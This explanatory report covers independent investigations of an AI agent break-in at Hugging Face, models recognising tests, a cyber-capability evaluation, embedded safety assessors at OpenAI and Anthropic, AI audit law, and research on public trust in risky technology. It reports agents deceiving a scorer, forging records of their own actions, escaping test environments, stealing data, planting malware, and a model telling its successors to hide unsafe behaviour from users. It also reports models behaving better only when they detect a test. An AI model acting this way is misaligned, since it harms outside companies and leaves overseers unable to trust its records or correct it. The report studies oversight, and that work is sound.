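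Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to address gaps in their data, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

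They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym required them to exploit a particular flaw that could not be exploited. They had worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method, so they looked for a way to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

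This corrected OpenAI's first account, which said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI later added that its own version of the scorer never checked the method, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers they had.

The investigators also tested how complete their data was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This mattered because OpenAI had selected the transcripts. It chose the first batch of about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. It supplied nearly 1,200 only for the third visit, using a simple search for agents that had used the board.

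Even complete records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries. They had no independent record, like the paper ballots in an election, to compare the transcripts with.

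Three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, only part of which the investigators could check by hand. The investigators reported that the agents made errors that took some time to notice, and often uncritically accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

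The agreement also excluded some of the most important questions from the investigation: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked, and whether the planned repairs would work. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could describe the terms of their access and say whether anything important was missing. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

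METR believes a thorough investigation needs more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access American investigators have after a plane crash.

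The criticism is fair, but the visit was worthwhile. The investigators changed the public understanding of why the agents attacked, and they had no fee to lose by embarrassing OpenAI. Their work is decent evidence about what the agents did in July, but almost no evidence about whether the next group of agents could do the same.

### Models that recognise a test

The agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that they were taking a test, and many of them behaved worse because they were trying to fool its scorer. AI researchers often worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test but behave differently in real use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to behave this way, but a model might learn to do so in training without anybody intending it.

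Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real example, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83%, compared with 92% for a group of people. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

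Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it does in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model took fewer covert actions when its written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not. The training may have worked very well, but part of the improvement could have come from the model becoming better at noticing tests.

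The audit example from the beginning of this report, in which a pass raised an undecided person's belief from 50% to 83%, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test of AI models has the same pass rates, 95% for safe models and 20% for unsafe ones, except that unsafe models recognise the test three times out of four and always behave well when they do. They then pass

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80,

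or 80% of the time, and a pass raises her belief only to 54%. (These figures are invented.) Running the test again would hardly help if the model recognises it again.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, or search a model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. The second method misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Monitoring models in real use avoids this problem, but by then a failure can do damage.

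### The Mythos Preview evaluation

Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem when a test measures what a model *can* do. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it cannot complete a task that is beyond its abilities, even if it detects that it is being tested.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could use it to improve their defences. There was some reason to doubt this explanation, because calling a product too powerful to sell also advertises it.

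The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation that month. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

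Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also lacked the active defenders that a real company might have, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. But even one complete run showed that the model could do something no earlier model had done in this test. The institute, which had nothing to sell, produced a result that supported Anthropic's central claim that the new model was considerably better at hacking.

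That claim was about a danger, which is easier to confirm than a claim about a safeguard because one successful attack proves that a model can attack. To show that Anthropic's restrictions would keep the wrong people from using the model, the institute would have needed to examine the restrictions. Even if its staff had found no way around them, that would have ruled out only the methods they tried.

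### Failures that the companies reported themselves

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

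Freedman and Hadfield, who support a bill in Congress for independent checks on AI companies, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This argument is strong for Anthropic but weaker for OpenAI, which would probably have had trouble keeping its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, and the address of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its investigation.

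An admission of failure is more credible than a claim of success, because a company has little reason to invent a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing details, which gave outsiders some reason to believe them on other matters. But a company can report only the failures it finds. Suppose one company has 10 serious failures in a year and finds eight, while another has 40 and finds four. If both report everything they find, the second will look twice as safe although it fails four times as often. Anthropic's record looked better before it searched its files, and a competitor that has not searched its own may still look better than Anthropic.

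California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate protection. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and calls the hack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the 80 incidents were cases in which OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents during testing. They were not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

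OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified, and that it had worked extensively and transparently to address it. The reply does not answer the allegation that its safety promises were deceptive, but it raises a real difficulty. If prosecutors use a company's own reports against it and leave alone competitors that disclose less, every company has a reason to look for fewer failures and report fewer of those it finds. Requiring all companies to monitor their models and report serious incidents would reduce this problem.

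The lawsuit could also produce evidence that OpenAI has not volunteered. Bonta's office already served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. His lawyers can now ask the court to order OpenAI to release internal records about the safeguards, which the METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to examine.

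## Outside assessors in AI companies and the new audit laws

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would supply embedded assessors to examine its models. These are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to non-public material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI chose all four groups and agreed different terms with each, so their findings will deserve different amounts of confidence.

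### Four levels of assurance

Ten months earlier, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had proposed a scale for stating how much an audit of an AI company can establish. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Some of his co-authors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in persuading companies to admit more auditors. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

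1. At AAL-1, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best that the industry does now.
2. At AAL-2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company.
3. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted when they examine the company's systems, internal processes and risks.
4. At AAL-4, they can also rule out any deception by the company that is serious enough to matter.

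Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Suppose a company wants to hide that an experimental model keeps escaping from its test environment. An AAL-1 audit of its latest product might not cover the experimental model, so the company could keep quiet. AAL-2 auditors might ask for incident records, but the company could leave out the worst incidents. AAL-3 auditors might compare the records with staff interviews and with logs of which projects used the company's computers, so the company would have to falsify several things consistently, and even that should fail at AAL-4.

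Nobody yet knows how to carry out an AAL-4 audit. The auditor would have to establish that she had seen every important record and that no person or AI agent, including the agents whose behaviour the records describe, had altered any of them. Attestation, which Apple's phones use to check a server, can show what software that server is running, but it can't show that the company has no other servers.

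An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, further reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

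### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access". The promise was fairly specific, since people know roughly what an employee can do. An employee can search the company's code, read its internal messages and ask a colleague why somebody stopped a test.

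Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. The company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying publication is ordinary practice for security flaws, but it makes less sense for a finding that no attacker can exploit, such as managers ignoring a warning.

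Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. A misaligned model might do the most damage while the company is using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, and a test of the model alone does not assess those procedures. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave unusually well.

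In October METR described the ideal access for independent experiments on unreleased models. Evaluators would have roughly the same access to the company's code and infrastructure, including its training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

### What the four groups agreed to

The November agreements give assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on the task. The table summarises the main differences.

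| Group | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two public reports, after redaction |
| METR (two assessments) | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how good are its monitors? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
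| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A public report covering released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

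OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, trade secrets or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Under similar rules for Apollo's reports, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can then tell readers how the omission affects its conclusions. This protects against some misleading reports, but "security risk" is a broad category and OpenAI decides what falls into it.

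The restrictions on talking to staff are more worrying. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

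Some of these rules are reasonable, because one employee's recollection may be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct it. But an employee who knows about a hidden failure can't raise it without her employer knowing. At the bank that stopped requiring two people to handle cards and PINs, nobody was willing to risk their career by objecting. A confidential conversation with an outsider might have revealed the problem, but Apollo's terms discourage such conversations.

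METR's agreement is narrow but gives it more freedom within the agreed limits, where it can set its own priorities and decide what to search for. It will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. METR's freedom matters because a random sample is much better evidence than a collection the company has chosen. If one transcript in 1,000 shows serious misbehaviour, 3,000 transcripts picked at random have a 95% chance of including at least one example (the rule of three again, used in reverse), but nobody could calculate the chance if OpenAI picked them.

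Even with a random sample, METR's investigators may fail to recognise misbehaviour when they read it, and they cannot learn about OpenAI's other training runs. The second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, would provide some evidence about those runs, since the same monitors may watch several models. OpenAI described its agreement to that assessment as preliminary.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most candid account of an assessor's own terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computers and workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and its report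 will list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and what difference this made.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction could matter a great deal, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of this kind. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal model, its public report could not mention them. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce cannot settle with the company's executives. The committee could act on a bad result, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

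Goodfire's assignment is harder to describe as an independent assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This could make the models safer, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but the firm might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which makes its relationship with the company it is assessing unusual.

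### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers said that the agreements fell well short of Altman's September pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The article argues that an independent investigation would leave the company less control over what investigators look at. It also discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

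Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to public radio that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company business only with colleagues on an approved list.

The Hugging Face attack supports her argument. An assessor with every agent transcript could have worked out what the models did, but would have learned little about why OpenAI's staff did not act on the early warning signs. Internal messages are an obvious place to look for the answer.

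OpenAI could reasonably refuse unlimited access to its Slack conversations, which are likely to include legal advice, personal information and plans that would interest competitors. But it could still grant limited access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, which is less attractive given how unreliable the AI assistants were in the Hugging Face investigation.

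The company replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list and request an official statement about something they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims.

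This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised something else two months earlier. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. He was also glad that the assessments were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them.

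The assessors accepted for similar reasons. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo Research's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal, and Apollo hopes the pilot will lead to broader access rights. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, though it has not settled the details with OpenAI. If the four groups had refused, outsiders would have learned nothing from them, and OpenAI might have found less demanding assessors.

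Accepting also has a drawback, because OpenAI can now say that four independent groups are assessing its models, and most people who hear this will never read the footnotes. The right to publish the limitations helps only if the assessors state them as prominently as their findings. If OpenAI withheld half of what the assessors asked for, they should disclose that in the same sentence as "we found no subversion."

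Signs of strain appeared within weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That would be much narrower than the four claims Apollo set out to assess, which extend to internal use. The article also reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The article is short, comes from a minor outlet and includes no reply from OpenAI to Meinke's remark, so Apollo's own reports will be better evidence of what happened.

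### The dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, and the dismissals became part of the argument about assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards, the three said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise. When the company announced the agreements in November, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors really have an employee's access and aren't just there to do a specific job.

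In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch (2026) used the dismissals to argue that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he has seen such disputes from the employee's side, but he also advocates for that side.

None of this establishes why OpenAI dismissed the three. People can criticise an employer correctly and still have lost their jobs for another reason, and employers often have good grounds for keeping personnel matters private. OpenAI says it is expanding outside access, not withdrawing it. Anyone can check Korbak's criticism on this point without relying on his word, by comparing the term "employee-like" with the terms that Apollo and Transluce have published.

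Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect the assessments. An outside group relies on insiders to tell it which records exist and which questions to ask. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. Staff who think colleagues lost their jobs for being too helpful, even if they are wrong, will probably be more careful about what they say to Apollo.

### Anthropic and Accenture

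Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. As described, this arrangement is much closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's agreements are.

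The objection is to Accenture as the evaluator, because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Their argument is sound, because an evaluator that has other business with a company could lose far more than its fee by publishing a damaging report. Some of the signatories may compete with Accenture for this work.

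The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded to the collapse by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor.

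Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. For now, outsiders can rely on either a well-connected evaluator with broad access at Anthropic or several less conflicted ones with narrow access at OpenAI. METR has begun investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which will provide a second view of at least one part of the company.

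### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

How much does it matter who pays? An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years on a trial with 473 plants, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They chose about half the plants at random to stay under the old rules. For the other half, they changed the system as follows:

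1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

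Bayes' rule shows how little the old reports were worth. Out of every 100 plants, 59 broke the limit and the auditors reported at most seven of them. A plant that broke the limit therefore had at least a 52 in 59 chance of a clean report, or about 88%. If every compliant plant also got a clean report, such a report would raise an undecided reader's belief from 50% to only

1 ÷ (1 + 0.88) ≈ 53%.

If the 80% improvement applied equally to particulates, the chance of a false pass would fall to about 18%, and a clean report would raise her belief to about 85%.

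The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change by statistical convention, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The researchers had changed only how the auditing worked, not the pollution limits or penalties. Gujarat later made random assignment of auditors its normal practice.

The experiment is strong evidence that letting a firm choose and pay its own auditor can corrupt an audit, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show which one mattered most. This makes it hard to apply to Transluce. Working without payment removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still chose Transluce, approves its staff and will decide whether to invite it back in 2027.

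Some of Gujarat's reforms would be hard to copy for AI. The state could assign auditors by lot because it had hundreds of plants and enough auditors. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few groups have the expertise to assess them. Some of those groups already have relationships with several of the companies. Central payment would be easier to copy, since AI companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size and someone else could choose the evaluators.

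Rechecking works best when there is something definite to measure. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and, if the first auditor was honest, get roughly the same number. A second team could also repeat a test of an AI company's misuse filters. It would be much harder to recheck a judgement that a model's reasoning shows no sign of deception, because two honest and competent assessors might disagree about the same transcript.

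Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke but often misreported it, so better incentives were enough to improve their reports. Even an honest AI assessor, however, may miss a dangerous model, because nobody has a reliable way to detect one. Better incentives would not solve that problem, though they would encourage assessors to admit that their tests are unreliable.

Finally, the plants cut their emissions because a regulator could punish them, or even close them, if an accurate report showed heavy pollution. If Apollo reports that an OpenAI model subverts its safeguards, the report may embarrass OpenAI, but Apollo cannot make the company do anything.

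### What the law adds

The White House accord gives outside assessors little help in getting access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without legal penalty. It may also be easy to comply with, because it doesn't specify what access assessors must get. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI's November agreements satisfied the accord, although they clearly did not satisfy Altman's pledge.

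California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, which would still be useful information.

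Two other California bills assigned responsibility differently. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have received some legal protection if a certified model caused harm. That protection is a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's factories could look for a friendly auditor. AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed that year, would have required auditors to register with a state agency from 2027. The agency would have published their details and collected reports of misconduct. Over time, such records could show how often a particular auditor passes something faulty, which readers of an audit usually don't know.

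The European Union has gone further in giving outsiders a right to examine AI models. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for independent external evaluators in many cases, but the law does not require an outside audit of every such model.

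If the documents a developer supplies do not show whether it is complying, the European Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code, or to the model through the same kind of connection customers use. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

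The threat of a large fine does not make the Commission's experts better than Apollo and METR at detecting hidden misbehaviour. The experts could also miss a model that a company uses only internally, because most of the Act's duties concern models that companies offer to others. But the developer does not choose or pay these experts, and it risks a penalty if it refuses them access.

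## How distrust affects public acceptance of risky technology

Few people will read an outside assessor's report on an AI company, but the public's votes, protests and purchases still influence which technologies go ahead. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the risks of technologies they do not understand in detail, and how far those judgements depend on trust in whoever runs them. Much of the early evidence concerns nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food.

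### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals' ranking mostly followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths of all 30 in an ordinary year.

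To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked people to rate hazards on several scales, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the effects are delayed. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced them to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly distributed, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky people considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

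The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that this kind of research mostly compares averages. Dread may explain why the public fears reactors more than bicycles, but it does much less to explain why one person fears a reactor more than her neighbour does. One possible reason is that the neighbour trusts the people who run it.

### Why bad news counts for more

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over technology came from distrust, not public ignorance or irrationality. His best-known evidence came from 103 college students, who rated how much each of 45 news items about a fictitious nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Slovic (1998) explains in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* that they had to treat each item as though it were the only news.

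Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Falsified records were among the most damaging items, while a year without problems barely raised trust. The only good news that had a powerful effect on many students was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant if they thought it unsafe. Slovic called the general pattern the asymmetry principle, because trust is easier to destroy than to create.

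Bayes' rule also predicts some asymmetry. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year and a badly run plant has a 10% chance (invented figures). A clean year is then 99 ÷ 90, or 1.1, times as likely at the well-run plant, so it raises an undecided neighbour's belief that the plant is well run from 50% to only 52%. A single failure lowers it to 9%. To return to 50%, she would need to see *n* clean years, where

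1.1^*n* = 10, so *n* = ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 24.

Someone who distrusts a plant could reasonably forgive it sooner if it got new managers, because the old record would be weaker evidence about them. The students in Slovic's study may have reacted more strongly than Bayes' rule would justify, but the study cannot show this, because nobody knows how much each invented event ought to have counted, and the good and bad events were not equally important.

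Later research found that existing opinions explain much of the pattern. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain, where most people were against GM food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted news about it to fit their views, but bad news still had more effect than good news on people in the middle. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. People who distrusted the nuclear industry also considered the good news less positive. This could be prejudice, but it is reasonable if they think the industry would announce good news whatever had happened.

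### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

People can judge the danger of cycling from experience, but hardly anyone can judge a nuclear waste store that way. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that in such cases people rely on what they think of the authorities in charge. They asked 91 people to assess 25 hazards, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. People who trusted the authorities saw lower risks and greater benefits in hazards they knew little about. For hazards they knew well, trust had no significant connection with perceived risks or benefits. But with 91 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak one.

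Trust also matters more when people are exposed to a risk that someone else controls, according to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*. People who live near a nuclear plant rely on its operator, while a mountaineer relies mainly on her own skill. The safeguards inside AI companies are an extreme case, because outsiders control none of them and can check very few.

*The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* describes research on a referendum about storing nuclear waste in Storuman, Sweden, which found that people can trust an operator and still reject its project. Sjöberg attributed this to doubt about whether scientists had yet discovered all the dangers, however honest and competent the organisation might be. Several studies found that such doubt predicted perceived risk better than distrust of the people in charge. Replacing the operator or adding an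 auditor would do little to reassure someone with this doubt.

### Does trust cause acceptance?

In many surveys, people who trust the nuclear industry are more willing to accept nuclear power, according to *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, which summarizes European and other studies. Researchers often explain this by saying that trust makes a technology seem safer and more useful, which leads people to accept it.

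Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British data on GM food to defend a rival explanation. They argued that people begin with a general feeling about the technology, and those who like it also trust its regulators and consider it safe. If so, trust is a sign that people accept GM food, and a campaign to raise trust in the regulator might not change anyone's mind about the food.

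The two explanations predict different patterns in survey data. Take invented correlations of −0.6 between trust and perceived risk, and −0.7 between perceived risk and acceptance. If trust affects acceptance only by changing how risky the technology seems, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be about

(−0.6) × (−0.7) = 0.42,

which makes it the weakest of the three. If acceptance comes first and separately affects trust and perceived risk, the weakest link should instead be the one between trust and risk.

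This comparison cannot establish the direction of causation. The second pattern would also appear if trust directly caused people to accept a technology and they then played down its risks. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that most studies are surveys that provide limited information about causes. He called for more experiments.

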